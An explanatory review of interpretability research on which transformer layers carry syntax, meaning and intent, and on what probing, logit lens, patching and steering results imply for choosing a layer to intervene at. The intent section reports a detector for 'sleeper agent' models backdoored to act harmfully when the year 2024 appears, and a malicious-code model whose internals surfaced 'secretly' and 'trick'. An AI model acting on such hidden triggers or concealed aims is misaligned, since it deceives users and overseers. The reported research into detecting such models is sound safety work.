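# Which transformer layers encode syntax, meaning and intent, and what this implies for where to intervene

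## What does it mean to say that a layer encodes syntax, meaning or intent?

A large language model produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the largest Llama 3.1 has 126. According to a popular description that came out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such models, the early layers deal with the form of the words, the middle layers with what the text is about, and the last layers with the next word. Engineers who want to change a model's behaviour without retraining it rely on this description to choose a layer to intervene at.

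"Layer 20 encodes syntax" can mean several things, and the experiments behind such statements differ in what they can establish.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads. Many tokens are whole words, but this model splits "Colosseum" into four, the last of which is "um". It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn works on these vectors.

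A layer, which some papers call a block, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and only forwards through the text: the vector at "city" can draw on "Colosseum", but the vector at "Colosseum" cannot draw on "city". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already there, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the whole step as

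$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the formula out layer by layer to show that $h_\ell$ equals the starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added.

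A measurement at layer 30 reflects the summed outputs of thirty layers, so finding a property there does not show that layer 30 computed it. An early layer's output stays in that sum unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the output map $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)$$

The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" gets the highest score. To continue the text, the model appends that token and runs again. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer the output map can decode the next token directly from it. The dispute is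 about what the residual stream holds in the layers between.

Comparisons between models use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, because models differ in how many layers they have. Layer 12 is the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 but only a quarter of the way up the largest, which has 48.

### The common account

The account distinguishes local form, syntax, meaning and communicative intent. In "John promised Mary to leave", local form includes spelling, the way tokens join into words, and the fact that "promised" is a past-tense verb. Syntax includes the relations between distant words, which determine that John, not Mary, is the one leaving. Meaning covers what a promise is and who or what the names refer to. Communicative intent is what the sender wants the sentence to achieve, perhaps to warn a host that one guest is going.

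Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* divides the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, into three ranges. It assigns layers 0–15 to syntax and embedding (the conversion of tokens into vectors), layers 16–53 to concepts, and layers 54–61 to the generation of tokens. The team arrived at this division by pushing the model towards a topic at different depths and reading the output. Pushing early layers tended to corrupt the grammar, and pushing late ones often produced repetition loops. Pushing the layers in between changed the topic while the text stayed fluent. The best single layer was 41, about 66 percent of the way through the model. The resulting advice is to intervene somewhere in the middle, and Billa calls the middle layer the standard heuristic for this kind of work.

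Ramp Labs present the layer roles as approximations. Their sweep covered four concepts and eight prompts, and another language model graded the results. Also, disrupting a layer and seeing what goes wrong doesn't prove what that layer does. A disturbance at layer 5 passes through more than fifty later layers, so ungrammatical output could mean that layer 5 handles grammar, or only that the later layers received vectors unlike any in training.

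In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark propose a more careful version with four stages, based on deleting and swapping layers in models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The model first assembles tokens into words and names, then builds increasingly semantic features, converts these into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the choice among them. They offer this as a hypothesis and warn that the stages overlap and that some kinds of token may be processed differently.

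### Four tools for looking inside

Much of the evidence about layers comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations, the vectors the model computes there. To find out whether layer 10 carries part of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves $h_{10}$ at each word, and trains the probe on the saved vectors. The model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind is linear:

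$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the possible labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples and repeats the process at every layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth. High accuracy shows that the vector contains enough information to recover the property but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not whether any later layer uses that information. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might have recovered it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which it describes as one of the field's most prominent, and sets out its shortcomings.

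The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output map before the model has finished:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The logit lens applies the model's output map to the vector at layer $\ell$, which gives a ranking of tokens. When Lincroft and colleagues gave the same Llama model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. However, training fits the output map to the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. Billa tested prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" on Gemma-2-2B. Even at its best layer, the logit lens put the right token first on only 28 percent of them, while adjusting the vectors beforehand with a small trained network gave the right token on all of them. A layer may therefore contain information that the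 lens doesn't show. The lens also reads out single tokens, so it is better suited to the name of a city than to a grammatical relation or a purpose. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, refines the method by replacing the direct reading with the average effect of a layer's activations on present and future outputs.

Probes and lenses only observe, whereas activation patching intervenes. It takes three runs. The researcher runs a source prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of") and saves its activations, runs a target prompt ("The Colosseum is in the city of") for comparison, and then runs the target again with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the source. Lincroft and colleagues overwrote the vector at "um", the end of "Colosseum", after layer 20. The model then answered "Paris". A common score for such an experiment is

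$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{M_{\mathrm{patched}} - M_{\mathrm{target}}}{M_{\mathrm{source}} - M_{\mathrm{target}}}$$

where $M$ might be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A value near 1 means that the one activation carried the whole difference between the prompts, and a value near 0 means that it carried none.

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the handling of the landmark, while swapping the English prompt for an Italian one locates the handling of the language. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can do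 a job alone, disabling one changes little. In some models, backup components restore about 70 percent of the lost effect. A successful patch at layer 20 shows that the information is present by that layer, but not which layer computed it, because the copied vector also carries what earlier layers computed. The information may have been there since layer 5.

Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to the residual stream while it runs. The usual recipe is the difference of means:

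$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{trait}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{no trait}), \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Ramp Labs built one such vector from about 70 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the sentences have the same structure but different topics. For example, one is about tracking receipts and categorising expenses, and the other is about workouts and exercises. Averaging over the pairs leaves mostly what the expense sentences have in common. A model asked about changing temperatures compares them to reimbursement cycles when this vector is added.

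Successful steering shows that intervening at that layer can change the output, but not how the model normally produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector may shift several features at once or work through a pathway largely unrelated to the ordinary mechanism, and that a vector that works on one task or model may fail on another.

### What the probe has learned by itself

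A probe can score well by memorising the label each word usually carries, without relying on any grammatical analysis by the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the word "walk" and assigns its usual label, "verb".

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe that learns them must be memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

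They tried this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the second could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising.

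The check can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes predict part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than from its second (96.6 percent), but selectivity is higher for the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 for the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise. The same doubt applies to any claim that early layers specialise in word-level properties, because the vectors in those layers are still closest to the bare token.

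*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks hardly resemble language, because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them, unlike in real text, and the ideal solver therefore only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 percent on random tags. This probe would rank last on selectivity among the probes compared, which contradicts the paper's other experiments. The paper also questions the assumption that only the probe, and never the model's representation, contributes to the control score. Selectivity thus seems safer for comparing probes of the same design than as an absolute measure.

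Difference-of-means directions need a different check. They cannot memorise in the same sense, because they are not fitted to the examples they are scored on. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore compares them with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled labels.

### Readable, used and changeable

"Layer 20 encodes who is leaving" can mean that a probe can identify who is leaving from the vectors at layer 20, that later layers use that information when the model produces a reply, or that changing those vectors changes whom the model names. Evidence for one of these claims is at best weak evidence for the others.

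Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) show in *Encoded but Not Decoded* that a probe can read information from a model that the model itself doesn't reliably use. They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Half follow the pattern of "John told Mary to leave", where the person leaving is the nearest noun, and half follow "John promised Mary to leave", where it is the more distant one. On the "promised" type, the best probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, identified the right person every time. The model itself, choosing between two paraphrases, often picked the nearest noun instead and was right only 58.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. On the "told" type it was right 95.8 percent of the time.

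The "promised" half contains only 24 sentences, and Lu and colleagues report the best result over all layers and several combinations of token positions, which inflates the probe's measured performance. This inflation is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

To establish use, a researcher has to interfere. Besides patching, one can remove what the probe found. If the probe reads a property along a direction $w$, subtracting the vector's component in that direction gives

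$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If performance drops, the model probably used the removed information, provided the subtraction took out little else. If performance holds, the test is inconclusive, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the model.

Whether probes can read a concept at a layer and whether intervening there changes behaviour are separate questions that need separate evidence. The common account conflates them when it says that concepts are in the middle layers, which often means that probes can read them there, and concludes that this is where to intervene. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found that intent was most readable at layer 24 of one small model, whereas the steering that worked in that model acted at layer 30.

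### Three things called intent

The word "intent" raises a similar problem. Kwon's study uses it in the proper sense of communicative intent, meaning the sender's purpose. For example, two messages both end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender has just admitted to being proud of the birdhouse and not usually sharing such work. In the other, the sender has asked for blunt criticism. The senders therefore want different replies to the same closing words.

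Safety research often uses "intent" to mean the harmfulness of a request, which is different from the purpose of the person asking. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose for opposite purposes, and the answer is equally dangerous. The best-known steering vector in this area is the refusal vector, which Barez and colleagues describe as the mean activation on prompts the model refuses minus the mean on matched prompts it should comply with. This difference captures something about the request, but also the fact that the model is about to refuse.

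Intent can also mean what the model itself is about to do. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. They built the detector by taking the difference between mean activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" and prompts where it answers "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 percent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them, so the result is better evidence of a detectable difference than of a general representation of bad intentions. *Verbalizable Representations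 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct sign of intent in a model trained to write malicious code, where the J-lens brought up the words "secretly" and "trick".

"Intent" can mean the sender's purpose or the model's next move, and the two can differ within a single model. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Kwon's probe perfectly distinguished proud senders from those who wanted criticism. Yet when the sender wanted only recognition, the model still gave unrequested feedback in about 35 percent of its replies. For those messages, a probe for the sender's purpose and a probe for the model's next move would have to produce different outputs, even at the same layer.

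## Which layers carry syntax, and which carry meaning?

The idea that a language model handles syntax first and meaning later comes in large part from two 2019 studies of BERT, a Google model from 2018. Unlike the models behind today's chatbots, which are trained to continue a text, BERT was trained to fill in hidden words. Its attention also runs in both directions, so the vector at a word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the large version has 24 layers.

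### The pipeline in BERT

Language software used to work as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

Three of the eight labelling tasks were grammatical: part of speech, constituents (is "the old man" a noun phrase?) and dependencies (is "man" the subject of "slept"?). The other five covered entity types, semantic roles, coreference, the finer properties of a role (did the participant act on purpose?) and the relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect. The probe received only the vectors at the words it had to label, so it had to link "she" to "Mary" using only the vectors at those two words.

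Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so Tenney and colleagues did not simply train one probe per layer. They gave each probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training set the weights:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell = 1$$

A large weight $s_\ell$ means that the probe found layer $\ell$ useful for the task, and the average $\sum \ell\, s_\ell$ condenses the weights into a single depth. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes that saw more and more of the model: only the starting vectors, then also layer 1, then also layer 2, and so on. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ joins, the expected layer for a task is

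$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Both measures gave the same order in BERT-large. Part of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

The two measures agree much more on the order of the tasks than on their location. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1–7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues explain the early improvements by noting that a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow statistics, and only the hard ones need the deeper layers. Because the expected layer averages over easy and hard cases, it can also fall on a layer that adds little. If layer 2 adds six points and layer 10 adds two, the expected layer is 4, even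 if layer 4 adds nothing.

Some semantic tasks had no clear location. For role properties and noun relations, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the probes kept improving through nearly all the layers. Syntactic information was concentrated in fewer layers. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that syntax becomes available before meaning than to the claim that meaning is in the upper layers.

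Individual sentences can also depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers of BERT-base labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, once the probes identified "toronto" as the one being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The semantic role helped to determine the entity type, which a strict pipeline would have fixed first. A model that attends only to earlier tokens has less room for such revisions, because the vector at "toronto" cannot use information from "in the playoffs".

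### How firm is the ordering?

The three-level version of the account comes from *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), which trained a separate probe for each layer. Each probe used a single vector from BERT-base, taken at the marker before the first word, to predict a property of the whole sentence. The paper grouped ten such properties into surface, syntactic and semantic ones. It also repeated every test on an untrained BERT, because even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input.

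They concluded that the bottom layers encode surface features, the middle layers syntactic features and the top layers semantic features. The table below gives the best layer for each property in their results, first by accuracy and then by gain over the untrained model.

| Property | Group | Most accurate layer | Largest gain over untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 3 |
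| Which words occur | Surface | 4 | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 6 |
| Top-level constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 9 and 10 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntactic | 9 | 9 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 9 |
| Singular or plural subject | Semantic | 6 | 9 |
| Singular or plural object | Semantic | 7 | 1 |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 12 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 9 |

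The surface features peak early, and sentence length then becomes harder to predict from the model's vectors. At layer 12, predictions from the trained model's vectors are 21.4 points less accurate than those from the untrained model's. Syntax and semantics are hardly separated by layer. The three syntactic properties peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic ones also peak at these layers. Five of these eight properties, two syntactic and three semantic, have their largest gain over the untrained model at layer 9.

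Many of the peaks are also nearly flat. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 percent from layer 5 to layer 12, so calling layer 9 the "tense layer" would be based on a difference of at most half a percentage point. The grouping is debatable too, because whether a subject is singular or plural counts as semantic here, even though English usually marks it with an ending on the noun.

Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both BERT studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and disputed the ordering. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) gives the ordering more support, reporting pipeline-like behaviour in both a monolingual and a multilingual BERT. But the mixing weights in that study rise and fall several times across the layers, so no single layer holds all the important information for a task. The pattern also varies between parts of speech. Nouns and adjectives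 become harder to identify in later layers, where the probe mostly confuses them with other content words.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) gives some independent support for the order of syntax before meaning, using a method that trains no classifier on grammatical labels. Li modelled the distribution of vectors from ordinary text at each layer of BERT and two related models, then measured how improbable the vectors of odd sentences were. Grammatical errors generally began to stand out at earlier layers than semantic anomalies did. In RoBERTa, one of the three models, violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. These results are evidence of where an anomaly becomes detectable, but not of how long the relevant information stays available in later layers.

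The results support the BERT pipeline only as a tendency. Simple properties of words can usually be read from earlier layers than properties that depend on several parts of a sentence. The results do not divide BERT into a syntactic region and a semantic region that could guide an intervention.

### Most studies find syntax in the middle

Probing studies mostly place syntax deeper than the early layers, where the common account often puts it. Ramp Labs, for example, put it in the first quarter of Gemma 3 27B.

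Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with 3,074 individual results. For 56 studies that used probes, they recorded where in the model the probes detected syntax best, which was most often the middle layers. They stress that these studies typically describe syntax as encoded more strongly in the middle layers, not only there. They note that authors draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places.

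BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results in the review, so the location of syntax is best established for a kind of model that few people now steer. The evidence is also limited by language, since 69 percent of the articles deal only with English. Another reason for caution is that probes recover syntax about equally often for all kinds of grammatical phenomena, although the models' behaviour is clearly better on some, such as agreement, than on others.

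One influential method, the structural probe, looks for the whole tree of grammatical relations in a sentence. The probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the vectors so that the distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the tree:

$$d_B(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2$$

*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), a survey of earlier work, reports that the best such probe on BERT-large used layer 15 of 24 and recovered 82.5 percent of the links between words. A related probe, using layer 16, identified the root of the syntax tree, usually the main verb, in 90.1 percent of sentences. Both layers are about two thirds of the way through the model.

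Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, applied structural probes to 13 newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sets of three questions, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". In all three, "what" and the word for the person eating are two steps apart in the standard tree. But in some theories of grammar, the second question has more structure between those words than the first, and the third has more still. If the models represent that extra structure, the distance the probe measures between the words should grow from the first question to the third, even though the probe's training never rewarded this.

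The distance was largest for the third type of question in all 13 models. Chen and Chin then compared the layer where the second type differed most from the first with the layer where the third type did. The two layers were different in every model. Chen and Chin consider it opportunistic to report only the best layer, so they report the share of layers at which an effect appears. A related effect, on the distance between the person eating and the verb "eat", appeared at most layers in every model.

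The mismatch shows that two closely related grammatical distinctions, measured with the same probe on nearly identical sentences, can peak at different depths. An engineer looking for "the syntax layer" would pick a different one depending on which distinction they measured. The mismatch concerns two contrasts on one pair of words, so it does not prove that every grammatical distinction has its own layer.

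Chen and Chin also found that the range of layers looks narrower when they intervene. They patched in the activation of a different main verb, such as "think" in place of "expect", and measured how the distances changed in later layers. In 8 of the 13 models, the two pairs of words moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and the change was concentrated near one layer, while the original contrasts spanned many layers. A change in later activations does not necessarily alter what the model writes.

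### Local form and syntax

Part of the disagreement over whether syntax is in the early or middle layers comes from counting local form as syntax. Part-of-speech tagging is a standard test of syntactic knowledge, but Limisiewicz and Mareček class it as a morphological task, one about the forms of words. A probe can often solve it from the word alone. In the data Tenney and colleagues examined, 89 percent of the tags could be predicted correctly from the starting vectors, before the first layer. The random-tag controls described earlier address the same problem.

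Subject-verb agreement shows the difference within a single task. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is nearer. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb and trained a probe at each layer of BERT-base to predict whether it was singular or plural. When no misleading noun came between the subject and the verb, the probe already scored 90.9 percent at layer 1 and reached only 95.7 at the best layer, layer 8. With one misleading noun, the score rose from 40.4 percent at layer 1 to 75.7 at layer 8. With four, it rose from 20.0 percent at layer 1 to 48.9 at layer 9, which is still no better than guessing.

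At layer 1, the agreement probe is probably relying on a nearby noun, since it does far worse than chance when nearby nouns mislead it. Someone who tested only the easy sentences could miss this and conclude that the first layer handles agreement. The information the probe needs in harder cases becomes readable about two thirds of the way through the model, although even there it is unreliable over long distances.

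Phrases show a similar pattern. Jawahar and colleagues grouped the vectors of short phrases such as "to demonstrate" and checked whether the groups matched the phrase types. The match was best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 (1 is perfect), and fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 from layer 7 onwards. Short phrases are close to local form, and information about them fades over the same layers in which long-distance agreement improves. The survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček reports that GPT-2's layers also differ by type of relation. Attention in lower layers follows links such as the one between a noun and its article, while attention in upper layers follows subjects more.

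A syntax probe can also succeed by using meaning. In "the dog buried the bone", a probe could pick out the subject because dogs bury things and bones do not. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* argues that the probing literature conflates syntax with meaning, and that no existing work had rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax. Reliance on meaning could also make syntax appear to be in the wrong layers. If meaning becomes richer in the middle layers, a probe that exploits it will do better there even if the grammatical information has not changed. Chen and Chin's questions are less exposed to this problem because they keep the people and the eating the same and, in a further test, the main verb as well.

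### Form and meaning in the same sentences

Separate probes are hard to compare because their accuracies are on different scales, as with part-of-speech and coreference probes. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) measured syntactic and semantic information with one method. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, which, at 671 billion parameters, is far larger than the models in most of this literature. The results were qualitatively the same in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

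The syntax data contain about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The meaning data pair each sentence with a paraphrase, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care".

They then asked whether the two halves of the collection are arranged alike at each layer. Suppose that sentence 40 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 among the originals. If the layer reflects what the pairs share, partner 40 should also be close to partner 12. With $r^A_{ij}$ as the rank of the distance between items $i$ and $j$ among the originals, $r^B_{ij}$ as the same among the partners, and $N$ as the number of pairs, the score is

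$$\mathrm{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

It is about 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, similarity between sentences of the same form stayed above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. It stayed above 0.4 when they averaged the vectors instead, which discards word order. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer. In Gemma3-12B, it rose earlier and then dipped.

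To check what produced these scores, Acevedo and colleagues computed two average vectors, or centroids, for each sentence, one for its form and one for its meaning. The form centroid averages the vectors of other sentences with the same parts of speech, which cancels much of their content. The meaning centroid averages the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which cancels much of the wording. The researchers then subtracted the sentence vector's component along a centroid, the same way a probe's direction is removed.

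Removing the form centroid lowered the similarity between sentences of the same form, and removing the meaning centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Removing the centroids of unrelated sentences instead generally had smaller effects. The best linear probe for part-of-speech sequence scored 85 percent. Its score fell to 10 percent without the form centroid but did not change without the meaning centroid. So the two kinds of information are partly separable even where they share layers.

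Removing meaning left the similarity of form almost unchanged, but removing form noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that some of the meaning is lost without information about where each noun stands relative to the verb. However, removing form slightly improved the results when they searched for the right paraphrase, which was among the top three for 90 percent of sentences, up from 85 percent. They do not resolve this discrepancy.

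This is good evidence that meaning has a more pronounced peak in the middle layers than form does. It is weaker evidence that syntax itself is equally present in every layer, because the experiment represents syntax as a sequence of parts of speech, and two sentences can share that sequence but differ in structure. In "He cut the rope with a knife", the last three words belong with the verb, while in "He knew the man with a beard" they belong with the noun. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples and found that their templates mostly correspond to one structure each, but a match at an early layer could still come from the parts of speech alone. The sentences also had at most ten words, which leaves little room for relations between distant words.

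Program code allows a cleaner contrast between syntax and meaning, because programs in different languages can do exactly the same thing. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) used programming problems with solutions in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they averaged the vectors over each program and compared solutions to the same problem. They also compared programs with copies whose variable names they had replaced with random strings. For syntax, they trained a linear probe to predict each token's node type in the program's syntax tree, such as whether it belongs to a loop or a function definition.

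In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity across languages was highest at about layers 8 to 15, and the syntax probe was least accurate at about layer 9. In the Qwen model, similarity was highest at layers 31 to 43, and the probe was least accurate at layer 36. The probe was most accurate in the earliest layers and recovered in the upper ones, where the model has to produce valid code again. Yin and colleagues call the middle ranges "concept layers".

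The concept layers are at different relative depths in the two models. They cover roughly 25 to 47 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and 48 to 67 percent of the Qwen model's 64. A rule such as "use the layer at 40 percent" would therefore select a concept layer in Llama but not in Qwen.

The fall in syntax does not show that the middle layers have lost the program's structure, because the node type of a single token is close to local form. In models of ordinary language, structural syntax tends to be most readable in the middle layers. The similarity score averages only over matching programs, so a layer whose vectors all point in roughly the same direction would score highly for unrelated programs too. Yin and colleagues partly address this problem by using the concept layers to detect programs that do the same job, a task in which unrelated programs must not look alike. They report that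 the method works without further training.

### Rich content in the middle layers

Evidence from practical uses of these vectors also points to the middle layers. Many applications represent each text as one vector to search for similar texts or sort them into categories, and by convention they take that vector from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 such tasks with several kinds of model and found that intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the last one. Because the last layer has to prepare the next token, the result is stronger evidence against using that layer than for using any particular middle layer. The advantage also cannot be credited to meaning alone, since style, topic and grammar can help sort texts too.

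Other work measures intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary, which can be far smaller than the thousands of numbers in each vector. In 2025, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues described a high-dimensional "abstraction phase" in transformers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review of 25 brain-imaging studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, cites related work by Antonello and Cheng in which intermediate layers build higher-dimensional representations that combine the parts of the input. Intermediate layers also tend to resemble brain activity more closely than the last layers do.

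A higher dimension means that the vectors differ from each other in more ways, but not what those differences are about. Acevedo and colleagues call the kind of linguistic processing in these layers an open question, and propose meaning as the answer based on their centroids. However, their form and meaning centroids together account for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. Better measures of syntax and meaning might account for more.

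The meaning centroid of an English sentence is the average of its six translations, with no English included. Removing it still makes English paraphrases less similar, most of all in the middle layers, so those layers must contain some information common to English and the other languages. Direct comparisons between English sentences and their translations gave a similar curve.

Models share grammar as well as meaning across languages, so what languages share in the middle layers is not necessarily meaning. Limisiewicz and Mareček describe an experiment on multilingual BERT in which structural probes trained on one language recovered syntax trees in another. Even in the hardest condition, the probes beat simple baselines by at least 6.9 percentage points. Graichen and colleagues cite a more direct test by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who found a mechanism for subject–verb agreement that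 Gemma 2B uses in both English and Spanish. Shifting the relevant activations for Spanish input in the direction computed from English changed whether the predicted Spanish verb was singular or plural. A vector that works in several languages may therefore carry an abstract grammatical feature rather than meaning.

### Meaning in the early layers

Some kinds of meaning can be read from layers well before the middle of the model. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B very short texts such as "An apple" and used classifiers to predict from the vectors at each layer whether the object had a certain feature, such as being edible. The test covered 300 objects and 20 features that people had named in a psychological study. Accuracy was highest at layers 2–7, within the first quarter of the model's 28 layers.

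More complex content was most readable at later layers. Bogdan tested whether two things were related ("church" and "organ"), whether an object was likely to appear in a scene, and whether an animal would eat a given food. These relations were most readable at layers 8–12. Bogdan also tested analogies between four things, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and scrambled versions of them. These were most readable at layers 10–15, although the difference from the simple relations was small.

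This fits an order based on how much the model has to combine, and it explains some of the disagreement over where meaning is encoded. Edibility is a property of a single word, while coreference, which came last in BERT, involves at least two expressions and often much of the sentence. Both count as "meaning", so the layer identified as semantic can be higher or lower depending on which one a study tests.

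The layer at which information is detectable also depends on the position where the vector is read. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated text and read the vector at the final word, the same facts about the opening words were still detectable, but at deeper layers. A late peak can mean that information has travelled a long way through the text rather than become more abstract. The best layer for a concept in the current sentence may therefore be wrong for the same concept mentioned a paragraph earlier.

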